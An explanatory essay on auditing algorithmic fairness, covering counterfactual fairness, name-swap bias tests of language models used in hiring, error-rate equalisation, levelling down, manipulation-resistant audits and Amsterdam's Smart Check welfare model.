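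### What the data cannot settle

Once the office has decided which routes to allow, it still needs the structural equations, and different equations can fit the same data perfectly. Suppose each taxpayer has two background values, *U*₀ and *U*₁, and the number of cash sources, *X*, is *U*₀ for people in group A and *U*₁ + 2 for people in group B. If *U*₀ and *U*₁ are independent and have the same distribution, the office's files would look exactly as they do under *X* = *U* + 2*A*.

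The taxpayer with six cash sources now has *U*₁ = 4, which gives no information about her *U*₀. As a member of group A, she could have had any number of cash sources found in that group. If 30% of its members have five or more, there is a 30% chance that the tool would have flagged her, whereas under the first equation it would certainly not have flagged her. Silva (2024), one of the criterion's inventors, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that no experiment could distinguish such models. Each person belongs to only one group, so nobody ever observes both values.

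One response, called partial identification, is to report the range of answers consistent with the data rather than a single answer. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) did this in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* for COMPAS, the reoffending score in the dispute described earlier. They reduced each variable to two values, counting a score above 5 as high. They then used an algorithm to find possible causal graphs from the data, and chose among them using background knowledge. Finally, they sampled many sets of equations that fit both the graph and the data.

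COMPAS passed the test for race, but only because the chosen graph contains no causal route from race to the score, which makes the effect zero whatever the data. Black defendants were still about 25 percentage points more likely than others to have a high score, and the method attributed 23.5 to 27.7 points to hidden factors associated with both race and the score, such as where people live. Rho and colleagues argue that this should still count as unfair. A simpler response is to doubt the graph. In an introductory example, they draw an arrow from race to criminal record because a biased judge may be stricter with some defendants. COMPAS might well have failed if the graph had included that arrow.

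The graph did allow an effect for sex, but the ranges were very wide. A woman charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior charges would have been 8 to 47 percentage points more likely to get a high score had she been a man. A woman charged with a felony who had more than two prior charges would have been 2 to 41 percentage points less likely. An auditor could report the direction of these effects but could say little about their size.

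The graph is usually uncertain too. Valério and colleagues note that ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different graphs. Their method resamples the data many times, runs a graph-finding algorithm on each sample, and calculates the switch rates under every graph it finds. A wide spread of rates means the verdict depends on the graph.

In a test on invented data with one group variable and two other inputs, 100 resamples produced 327 graphs. Assuming that nothing else in the data could cause a person's group cut this to 109 and made the results much steadier. When the researchers forbade any arrow from the group to one of the inputs, the scores became steadier still, but the measured discrimination fell. A narrow range of scores therefore shows only that the graphs give similar scores, which may be because the auditor has ruled out the true graph. On real data, including the COMPAS records,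 Valério and colleagues report finding well-known biases with high confidence, even with few assumptions.

An office that tests for counterfactual fairness should write down two or three causal graphs that informed people would defend, including people from the groups concerned, and publish the result for each graph.

### Whether the criterion is just demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that a much simpler test, comparing flag rates across groups, gives the same answer, which would make the counterfactual test unnecessary. They prove that a counterfactually fair tool flags every group at the same rate if background factors are distributed alike in every group. If nobody in group B would get a different result as a member of group A, then group B's flag rate is the rate those people would have had in group A. If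 their backgrounds are also distributed like those of the people in group A, that rate equals group A's actual rate.

This half of the argument is sound and useful. The invented tax tool flags 20% of group A and 40% of group B, so if the two groups' backgrounds are alike, it fails counterfactual fairness, and the office can know this without writing equations. But if auditors needed less suspicion to pick returns from group B for the test, the two groups in the test may well have different backgrounds.

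Rosenblatt and Witter also claim the reverse, that any tool with equal flag rates can be made counterfactually fair by a trivial change. They prove this by defining the tool's output as the background variable. Since background variables don't change with the group, neither does the output. Silva objects that this treats a mathematical construction as a real cause. A tool could flag the fifth of group A with the highest *U* and the fifth of group B with the lowest. The flag rates would be equal, yet under *X* = *U* + 2*A* every person flagged would not have been flagged in the other group.

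Rosenblatt and Witter accept that the reverse claim can fail when the causal model is fixed in advance, but they let the tester choose the model. Silva has the stronger argument, because a causal model chosen to make the tool pass is no evidence of how taxpayers' lives would have gone if they had belonged to a different group.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that the basic counterfactual fairness criterion requires equal admission rates for women and men at Berkeley, if no hidden factor influences both gender and the other variables. A university that treated all applicants to the same course alike would then fail the test because women and men applied to different courses. Anyone who considers that result wrong needs the path-specific version, which can allow gender to affect admission through course choice.

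### When a causally fair rule is a lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to enforcing counterfactual fairness because of its consequences. They simulated 100,000 college applicants, in which one racial group had fewer educational opportunities, which lowered its members' preparation and test scores. The college knew only each applicant's race and test score, and wanted to produce graduates and admit a diverse class. The only counterfactually fair policy was to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of test score or race. Another policy with the same number of places would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

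This is because the criterion requires the applicant with the highest chance of admission to have the same chance as the average of the people she might have been in the other group. Nobody has a higher chance than hers, so the average can match it only if all of them have the same chance as her. If she might have had any test score in the other group, everyone in that group must have the same chance, and the same reasoning then applies to her own group. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

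The researchers prove that this result holds beyond the one simulation. Under mild conditions, for almost every possible population, a policy that satisfies path-specific or counterfactual fairness has an available alternative that every decision-maker who values both achievement and diversity would prefer, however they weigh the two.

The tax example as first described is an exception to the lottery result. If changing group shifts everyone's *X* by the same amount, the office can use two thresholds that differ by that amount, such as 50 and 70. Under the second set of equations, where *U*₀ and *U*₁ are unrelated, any fair rule based on group and cash sources must flag everyone with the same probability. The office can't tell from its files which case it is in. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect uniform shifts to be rare, and they are probably right, since being shut out of salaried work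 will affect some people much more than others.

Silva responds to the related worry that a counterfactually fair score may ignore a real risk. A business owner whose customers are prejudiced against them is more likely to default on a loan, and a lender that ignores this may leave the owner in debt. Silva concedes the point, but thinks society could share the cost of failure, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks. Silva also notes that the criterion constrains predictions, and that decision-makers can consider other factors.

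That position is reasonable for a government, but it doesn't help a college choose its next class. The objection is much weaker against using counterfactual fairness as a test. An office that finds a high switch rate knows that group membership affects results through some route, and it can look for that route without holding a lottery.

### Whether anyone can change a person's race

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has raised a more basic objection, that no one could change a person's race and leave the rest of the person the same. Being Black in the United States consists partly of having been treated in certain ways and having lived with a certain history. If a tester removes all of that, it is unclear who is left to compare. Nilforoshan and colleagues agree that anyone who treats race as a cause must specify what changing it would mean.

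Kusner and colleagues answer that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which could happen even if they could not all happen together. They add that it would be odd to say race cannot cause anything, since the complaint about discrimination is that it does. This seems right, but it favours a model that spells out the changes, which the "2*A*" in the tax example does not. The office would learn more by asking whether it would have flagged the taxpayer if salaried employers had been willing to hire her.

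Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by changing what the decision-maker *perceives*, for example by putting a different name on a job application. Economists have tested employers this way for decades, and the same test is now common for language models that screen applicants.

### Swapping names on applications to a language model

The tester gives the model two copies of an application under different names and compares the answers, which requires no causal model. Most pairs get the same answer twice, so the information is in the discordant pairs, where the answers differ. If *b* pairs favour one group and *c* favour the other, out of *n* pairs in all, the gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. McNemar's test checks whether luck could explain it by calculating

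(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

which exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time if the model favours neither group.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 such pairs through each of fourteen language models, using real entry-level job postings and invented candidates with distinctively Black or white names. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to offering each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points (McNemar's statistic is about 186). Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8.

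The net gap can leave out most of the answers that change with the name, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, 3.0 points, but its answer changed with the name in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. All the later models, including those with no clear gap, changed their answer in at least 2% of pairs. The share of discordant pairs is more relevant to an individual applicant than the net gap. Some of those changes may have nothing to do with race, so a tester should also swap names within the same group and see how often that changes the answer.

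Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gap in the other direction. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models then estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got estimates that were higher by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. A model could therefore invite women to interview slightly more often and still suggest paying them less, so an employer should test every output it plans to use.

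Their versions differed in pronouns, affiliations and descriptions as well as names, so a woman might be "understanding" where a man was "technical". In a smaller test on 300 résumés with identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models given the recruiter role, but in only one of four given the senior expert role. Changing only the descriptions from female-coded to male-coded raised it in all eight cases. Whether the effect of the descriptions is bias depends on why they differ, which is the path-specific question again. According to Keita and colleagues, another recent project, PopResume, separates differences that arise through qualifications from those that arise through demographic proxies.

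The choice of markers also matters, because names hint at class and education, and a test with few names may be measuring those. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) adds awards and organisational roles that hint at a candidate's group. Testers should check that the model picks up these hints. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group, the models recognised Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time, but white versions only 8% of the time. In most of the misses, they answered that they couldn't tell.

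### Realistic prompts

A model that passes a swap test in the laboratory can still fail in an employer's own system. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on real résumés from people in information technology and asked several models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

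The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, the same models with the same instructions produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering removed these gaps, but they came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

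Removing names did not solve the problem. The researchers added membership of an alumni network to anonymised résumés, from either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the candidates from the Black institutions. A college can signal things other than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

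The models' explanations would not have revealed any of this. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the candidate's race or gender was changed, but neither appeared in its reasoning. Even these prompts were simpler than real ones, since most had no detailed job description. Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, so the results are a better guide to how swap tests can mislead than to how today's models behave. An employer should run the test with its own prompt, job advertisements and settings, and repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model.

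### What a swap leaves in place

A swap test keeps every other fact fixed, so it can't detect discrimination that works through those facts. Suppose a screening tool marks down anyone with a three-year gap in employment. If a tester changes the name on a mother's application to a man's, the gap remains, so the tool marks down both versions and passes the test. The same thing happened with the cash income sources. Swap tests also can't show whether a tool chooses capable people, because the two candidates in each pair are equally capable by design.

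Some methods fall between swapping only the group marker and building a full causal model. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, resets the marker and a list of known proxies to values typical of the advantaged group, then scores the person again. This needs no causal graph, but Barach acknowledges that the test misses any proxy not on the list. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, point out that changing only the marker can produce unrealistic profiles, such as a member of one race living in a district where almost everyone belongs to another. They instead pair each loan applicant with a real person from the other group who has similar finances and the same recorded outcome, and compare how the model treats the two.

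For the taxpayer with six cash sources, matching would select someone in group A who also has six, and the tool would pass. Resetting proxies would catch the problem if the tester had listed cash sources as a proxy. Both methods, like the path-specific version, require the tester to decide in advance which facts are legitimate grounds for a decision. These two methods don't use a graph, so the tester can more easily make that choice without noticing.

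## Deciding what a gap means and what to do about it

An organisation will nearly always find some gap between groups, whichever metric it chooses. The tax office's tool flags 20% of honest returns in group B and 7.5% in group A. Before acting, the office needs to know how large a gap it would accept, what caused this one, and whether the available remedies would help anyone.

### Setting a tolerance

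An organisation's tolerance, the largest gap it will accept, is easier to choose as a number of people than as a percentage. Suppose the office will run its tool on 50,000 returns a year from each group, and the rates stay the same as in the test. Of group B's returns, 30,000 will be honest, and the tool will flag 6,000 of those. At group A's rate it would flag 2,250, so the gap means 3,750 extra needless audits a year. If the office thinks it could defend at most 600 extra audits, its tolerance is 600/30,000, or 2 percentage points.

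No single tolerance suits every tool, because a flag does much more harm in some settings than in others. There is also no statistical reason to use one. Suppose a tool's true FPR is 20% in both groups. With 30 honest returns from each group, chance alone produces a measured gap of more than 5 points about 63% of the time, but with 3,000 from each it almost never does. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) argues that fixed cut-offs such as the four-fifths rule wrongly treat a group of 10 like a group of 10,000, and proposes significance tests that adapt to group size. But with enough data even a trivial gap is significant, so an organisation still has to decide which gaps matter. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore tests whether the evidence shows a gap larger than a limit fixed in advance.

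A cut-off borrowed from elsewhere can also be wrong because of where people live. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) simulated cities and measured how often people in areas with more members of a protected group got worse outcomes than similar people elsewhere. Even a fair system produces some of these cases by chance, and the number depends on the city. A cut-off taken from another population wrongly flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems as unfair. Calculating a cut-off for each population reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.2%, close to the 5% target. It also reduced the share of unfair systems caught from 27.4% to 22.4%, so most unfair systems passed with either kind of cut-off.

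Anterior, a US company whose software helps health insurers decide whether to approve treatment, published an example of how to apply a tolerance. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) compared the software with nurses' decisions on 7,166 cases and allowed a gap of up to 5 points in either direction. A comparison passed if the whole confidence interval lay within that range, failed if the whole interval lay outside it, and was otherwise inconclusive. Most comparisons passed, but the one by race and ethnicity was inconclusive because the groups were too small.

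Anterior was right not to call that last result a pass. Its choice of metric is weaker, because it counts wrongful approvals and unnecessary referrals to a human reviewer as the same kind of error. If one group got more wrongful approvals and another got more unnecessary referrals, their error rates could match even though only the group with more referrals was waiting longer for treatment.

### Comparing the tool with the process it would replace

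A tool with a large gap may still be an improvement if the present process is worse. The tax office can't use its 2,000 test returns to compare the two, because its auditors chose all of them. The present process audited all 1,400 honest taxpayers in that sample and the tool flags only 180 of them, so the comparison could make the tool look far better than it is.

The office needs a random sample of returns. Its auditors and the tool should each pick the same number of returns from it, without seeing the other's choices. Suppose the tool's FPRs are again 7.5% in group A and 20% in group B. If the auditors' FPRs are 9% and 26%, the tool flags fewer honest people than the auditors do in both groups. If the auditors' FPRs are 12% and 14%, the tool flags fewer honest people in group A but more in group B.

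Average accuracy doesn't reveal gaps between groups. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) describes a model that helps San José, California, choose which apartment buildings to inspect for safety. On past data, its precision (PPV) was 30% higher than that of the city's existing system. But the initial models favoured richer neighbourhoods, where they found a larger share of the seriously unsafe buildings than in poorer ones.

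### Finding the cause

The office should check the sample and the labels before anything else, because it calculates all the other evidence from them.

| Possible cause | How to check | What points to it |
|---|---|---|
| A small or unrepresentative sample | Repeat the test on fresh, randomly chosen cases | The gap changes a lot, or its confidence interval is very wide |
| Wrong labels | Recheck some labels, and compare people with equal scores on another outcome, such as appeals | Flagged people in one group turn out to be honest more often than the records show |
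| Different base rates | Put the base rates into Chouldechova's formula | PPVs and FNRs are similar, and the FPRs differ in line with the odds of a positive label |
| The threshold | Recalculate the gap at several thresholds | The gap is much smaller at a nearby threshold |
| Inputs that predict worse for one group | In each group, find how often a random positive case outscores a random negative one | The figure is lower in one group, which may have both a higher FPR and a higher FNR |
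| Inputs that stand in for the group | See whether each input predicts the label within each group | An input predicts labels across everyone but not within either group, and removing it narrows the gap at little cost in accuracy |

In the tax example, the gap is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation, and by Chouldechova's formula the different base rates account for all of it. The office should still recheck the labels used to calculate those base rates and look for better data.

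These patterns suggest causes but don't prove them. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows that situations with different causes can produce exactly the same statistics on groups, labels and outputs, even though people might judge those situations quite differently. Telling them apart requires examining the inputs and how they came about.

### Choosing a response

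If the label is the problem, the office can predict a different outcome, as Elzayn and colleagues did in their simulation of tax audits. If the inputs contain too little information about one group, the office can look for better ones, such as sales records from online marketplaces. It can also give some training cases more weight, as Amsterdam did with a tool for screening welfare applications.

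The office could also look for an equally accurate model with smaller gaps. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as how many decision rules a model may combine. Cruz and Hardt note in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) that changing these settings alone can produce a wide range of gaps. The office could train a few hundred versions, discard those that fall below a set accuracy, and choose the one with the smallest FPR gap. It should then test that version on fresh data, because the smallest of several hundred measured gaps is small partly by chance.

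This search doesn't always succeed. Rodolfa and colleagues trained many models to pick people in Johnson County, Kansas, for mental health support before they returned to jail. All the unadjusted models had large racial gaps, so choosing among them would not have been enough. They also tried picking the best model for each group, but this worked poorly for Hispanic people, who were only about 11% of the population. With so few cases, a model could look good by chance and then do worse the following year.

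The office could instead set a different threshold for each group, if the law allows it. If no remedy brings the gap within the tolerance, and the tool is no better than the auditors for the people it burdens, the office should not use it.

### Equalising the tax tool's error rates

Hardt and colleagues devised a way to equalise error rates without retraining the tool. Their method randomly changes some of the tool's outputs, with probabilities that depend on the output and the person's group. For each group, someone has to set the probability *k* that a flagged return stays flagged and the probability *r* that an unflagged return becomes flagged.

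Suppose the office leaves group B alone and adjusts group A to match B's FPR of 20% and TPR of 70%. In group A, the tool flags 7.5% of honest returns and 70% of returns with errors, so *k* and *r* must satisfy

0.075*k* + 0.925*r* = 0.2 and 0.7*k* + 0.3*r* = 0.7.

The solution is *k* = 0.94 and *r* = 0.14. The office keeps 94% of group A's flags and flags 14% of its unflagged returns at random. On average, this gives:

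| Group A | Errors caught | Errors missed | Honest, flagged | Honest, not flagged | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 140 | 60 | 60 | 740 | 7.5% | 30% | 70% |
| After | 140 | 60 | 160 | 640 | 20% | 30% | 47% |

The tool now satisfies equalised odds, but it flags 100 more honest people in group A, catches no more errors, and changes nothing for group B.

Hardt and colleagues find the probabilities by linear programming, a standard technique that here minimises the total harm from mistakes while keeping the rates equal, so the result above doesn't come from a careless choice of numbers. For the tax tool, the solution above does the least harm if a missed error is between two-thirds and about six times as bad as a needless audit. If a missed error is less bad than that, the least harmful way to satisfy equalised odds is to flag nobody.

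The office could help honest people in group B by keeping a random 37.5% of that group's flags and adjusting group A to match. The FPR would be 7.5% in both groups, but the tool would miss 74% of the errors in each. If the office has scores as well as flags, it can set group-specific thresholds instead, which usually wastes less information than changing flags at random.

### The levelling-down objection

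Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone. They imagine a tool that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Its developers first flag more of the doubtful cases among Black patients, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. When they can't take this any further, they could close the remaining gap by telling some high-risk white patients they are low-risk. More white patients would then have undetected cancer, and no Black patient would be better off.

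Developers can easily close a gap partly by lowering one group's rate without meaning to. If they require equal rates and the highest possible accuracy, the changes that lose the least accuracy are to the cases the classifier is least sure about, and both groups have some. The usual result is that one group's rate rises and the other's falls until they meet. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from both Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, two popular software packages. A report that gives only the gap would not show that one group's rate had fallen.

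Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that levelling down can occasionally serve a larger purpose. When opponents sued to stop same-sex marriages, Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences until the courts had settled the question, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. But few developers have a larger purpose of this kind when they level down. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept equality metrics for diagnosing a problem but object to using them as the target.

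A company can also level down in a live system. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta adjusts who sees housing advertisements so that their audience is closer in sex and estimated race to the people eligible to see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with the adjustment applied to one in each pair. The adjustment narrowed the racial gaps, but the adjusted advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average. In four of six tests with an advertisement for a hair product, both groups being compared saw it less. The researchers also tried dividing an advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's method did.

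Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with a minimum standard for every group, which they call levelling up. The tax office could require an FPR of at most 10% in each group. Group A already meets this, so harming its members wouldn't help, and the office would have to reduce needless audits in group B. The software package *OxonFair* (2024) can enforce limits of this kind, such as a requirement to find at least 70% of the positive cases in every group. However, as *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out, levelling up doesn't settle which rate the standard should apply to, and neither does equality. Somebody also has to choose the level, and a group can meet it while faring much worse than another.

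### Replies to the objection

Hardt and colleagues answer with an argument about incentives. If an organisation must give every group the error rates of the group it predicts worst, its costs rise, so it has a reason to improve its predictions for that group. In the tax example, the office has to pay for 100 extra audits. If better data cut group B's FPR to 10%, group A's would need to rise only to 10%. The argument may work for a lender, which loses money when it turns away good customers. It is much less convincing for a tax office, because the 100 honest taxpayers bear much of the burden and can't improve the data.

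Other evidence suggests that a gap can be closed without much damage. Rodolfa and colleagues studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or projects: the ones in Johnson County and San José, one for pupils at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador, and a simulated one for classroom fundraising appeals in the United States. In each, they compared recall (another name for the TPR), which here is the share of those in need whom the programme would reach. Without adjustment, the gaps in recall ranged from 50% in Johnson County, where it was higher for white people, to as much as 250% in El Salvador.

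Rodolfa and colleagues then set a threshold for each group that equalised recall while keeping the total number selected the same, and tried these thresholds on later data. The gaps shrank substantially, and precision changed by less than 1 percentage point in all four cases. They suggest that precision changed so little because the programmes selected so few people. If people just above one group's threshold have a 60% chance of needing help and people just below the other group's have a 58% chance, replacing 20 of the first with 20 of the second loses less than one correct selection on average. They expect a larger loss of precision where a programme selects many people, or where the data predict much less accurately for one group.

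This is good evidence that recall can be equalised with little loss of accuracy when a flag brings help, but it doesn't justify the extra audits of group A in the tax example. In Rodolfa and colleagues' programmes, every place that one group lost went to somebody in another, whereas the extra audits in group A spared nobody in group B. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) makes a related distinction between a group's losses from limited capacity and its losses from the fairness method.

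More sophisticated methods may not avoid the problem. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, many of them with techniques designed to make models fairer. By taking the most accurate model and setting a separate threshold for each group, they could match or beat the accuracy of every other model at the same gap in error rates. But they measured only accuracy and the size of the gap, so their results don't show whether any group ended up better off.

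The loss of accuracy from making a model fairer is not always negligible. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, built fairness into a model that makes predictions from tables of data it has never seen. Across 120 tasks based on US census surveys, fairness improved by 32% to 75% compared with the strongest ordinary model of this type, and accuracy fell by 2% to 11%.

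### Passing a test without being fair

An organisation can often get its tool to pass by choosing the test after seeing the results. The tax office could report only the metrics its tool passes, merge group B with a larger group, quote results for a threshold it doesn't intend to use, or raise its tolerance to 13 points.

The office could also edit the sample. If it removed 81 of the 120 honest returns that the tool flagged in group B, the group's measured FPR would fall from 20% to 7.5%, matching group A's. An outsider who looked only at FPRs would see nothing wrong, but the edit would raise group B's PPV from 70% to 88%. This is one reason to ask for all four counts in every group.

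Badly written rules make such choices easier. The settlement with Meta counts how often an advertisement appears, not how many people see it. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. For race, Meta must keep the mismatch below 10% for 81% of the larger housing advertisements, but it may choose which 81%. The researchers calculated from data on political advertisements that leaving out the biggest 19% would exempt about 79% of all showings, though they had no evidence that Meta does this.

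The dated document recommended earlier is the simplest defence. Jafta and colleagues' protocol likewise starts with written declarations of which people count as comparable and how much outcomes may legitimately vary from place to place. They warn that someone who chose the permitted variation afterwards could tune it to produce any verdict. An outside body can also hold the test data so that developers can't fit the classifier to it.

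### Audits that resist manipulation

Even a well-planned audit fails if the organisation shows the auditor something different from what the public sees. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library. Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the terms Japanese regulators used to search for scams, run the same searches, and deleted the results.

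A company that can recognise an auditor's queries needs to change very few answers. To bring a gap in flag rates down to the tolerance, it must change at least

(gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group in the audit.

With 200 people from each group and a gap 1 point over the tolerance, that is two answers.

Godinot and colleagues' protocol makes cheating harder by hiding which answers the auditor checks. The auditor and the company agree on a long list of cases, and the company commits to an answer for every one. The auditor then looks up a random selection using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that lets someone read entries in a database without its owner learning which, so the company can't falsify only the answers that will be checked. The auditor also includes some cases whose real output it already knows, perhaps from having been an ordinary customer earlier.

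The researchers used the COMPAS data to calculate how the hidden selection would affect a company trying to hide half of a 16.4-point racial gap. In an ordinary audit, the company would have to change 39 of 1,389 answers, and an auditor with 50 known outputs would catch it 68% of the time. With the hidden selection, it would have to change 156 of 2,778 answers, and the auditor would catch it 90% of the time.

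The higher figure assumes a cautious company that removes the whole gap to improve its chance of passing. By the same formulas, a company that accepted a roughly even chance of passing could change only 78 answers, and its risk of being caught would again be 68%. Small groups remain hard to protect. In a data set of social media posts where the smallest language group was 8% of cases, 50 known outputs would expose the manipulation less than 3% of the time, even with the hidden selection.

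The company also knows the full list of cases, so it could falsify its answers to them and leave its real service unchanged. An auditor can guard against this by collecting more outputs through ordinary customer accounts, at times the company can't predict, and checking that they match the answers the company gave in the audit.

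## Finding out whether the result holds after launch

After launch, staff use a tool on different people from those in the test and begin to act on its output. Either change can create a gap between groups that the test didn't show. The best-documented case is Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to decide which applications for welfare benefits to investigate. The city tested the model for bias, found some and apparently removed it, but then found different gaps when it used the model on real applicants.

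### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to the investigations department. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may arrive late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first decision. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases.

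The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, and flagged applications with a score above 0.56. It did not use sex, nationality or age. The developers had dropped age after an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected to it, though the council still wanted the project stopped.

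In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes its own tests and reports two weaknesses in the training data. The label recorded whether an application was "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was partly a subjective judgement. More than half of the past cases had a positive label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A model trained on such cases will tend to overstate the risk that an ordinary applicant poses.

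Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*). The officials could not exactly reproduce their earlier split between training and test data, so the figures below may be slightly off.

### Which applicants the first model treated worse

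Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. The FPR divides the same number by only the people with a negative label. In the tax example, the false positive share is 6% in group A and 12% in group B. The city wanted each group to bear the same burden of wrongful investigations, and argued that the share of flags that are wrong reflects efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

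Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the city's first model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| FPR | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrong flags among all flags (1 − PPV) | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants were treated worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants on the last. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the flag rate was 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken.

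The figures probably come from the past investigations that the city used for training and testing, although Lighthouse Reports does not name the data set. Dividing each group's false positive share by its FPR gives the share of that group with a negative label, which implies base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Rates that high fit the past investigations. However, Lighthouse Reports gives the same 30% difference in false positive share when it describes a later trial on recent applications, so the source isn't certain.

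The city's metric, the false positive share, is easier to calculate than the FPR because investigators need to recheck only the flagged applications. For the FPR, they would also need to know how many of the unflagged applicants were honest. But the false positive share equals (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is the base rate, so equalising it across groups leaves their FPRs unequal whenever their base rates differ. With base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still be about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as an honest Dutch one.

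### The caseworkers' gaps and the reweighting

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

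Unusually, the city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes. Their gaps ran the other way, since they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

The developers then reweighted the training data. In the standard method, each case's weight is the number of cases with its group and label that there would be if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In the tax office's test, for example, 30% of all returns contain errors, so each group of 1,000 would have 300. A return with errors gets a weight of 300/200 = 1.5 in group A and 300/400 = 0.75 in group B, and an honest return gets 700/800 = 0.875 in A and 700/600 = 1.17 in B. Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 30%, which makes the learning algorithm less likely to treat signs of belonging to group B as signs of error. Amsterdam's weights worked in the same direction, raising the influence of Western applicants with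 errors and non-Western applicants without them, and lowering the influence of the rest.

Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal, but the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong had grown, as often happens when base rates differ. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city did nothing about the gap between men and women.

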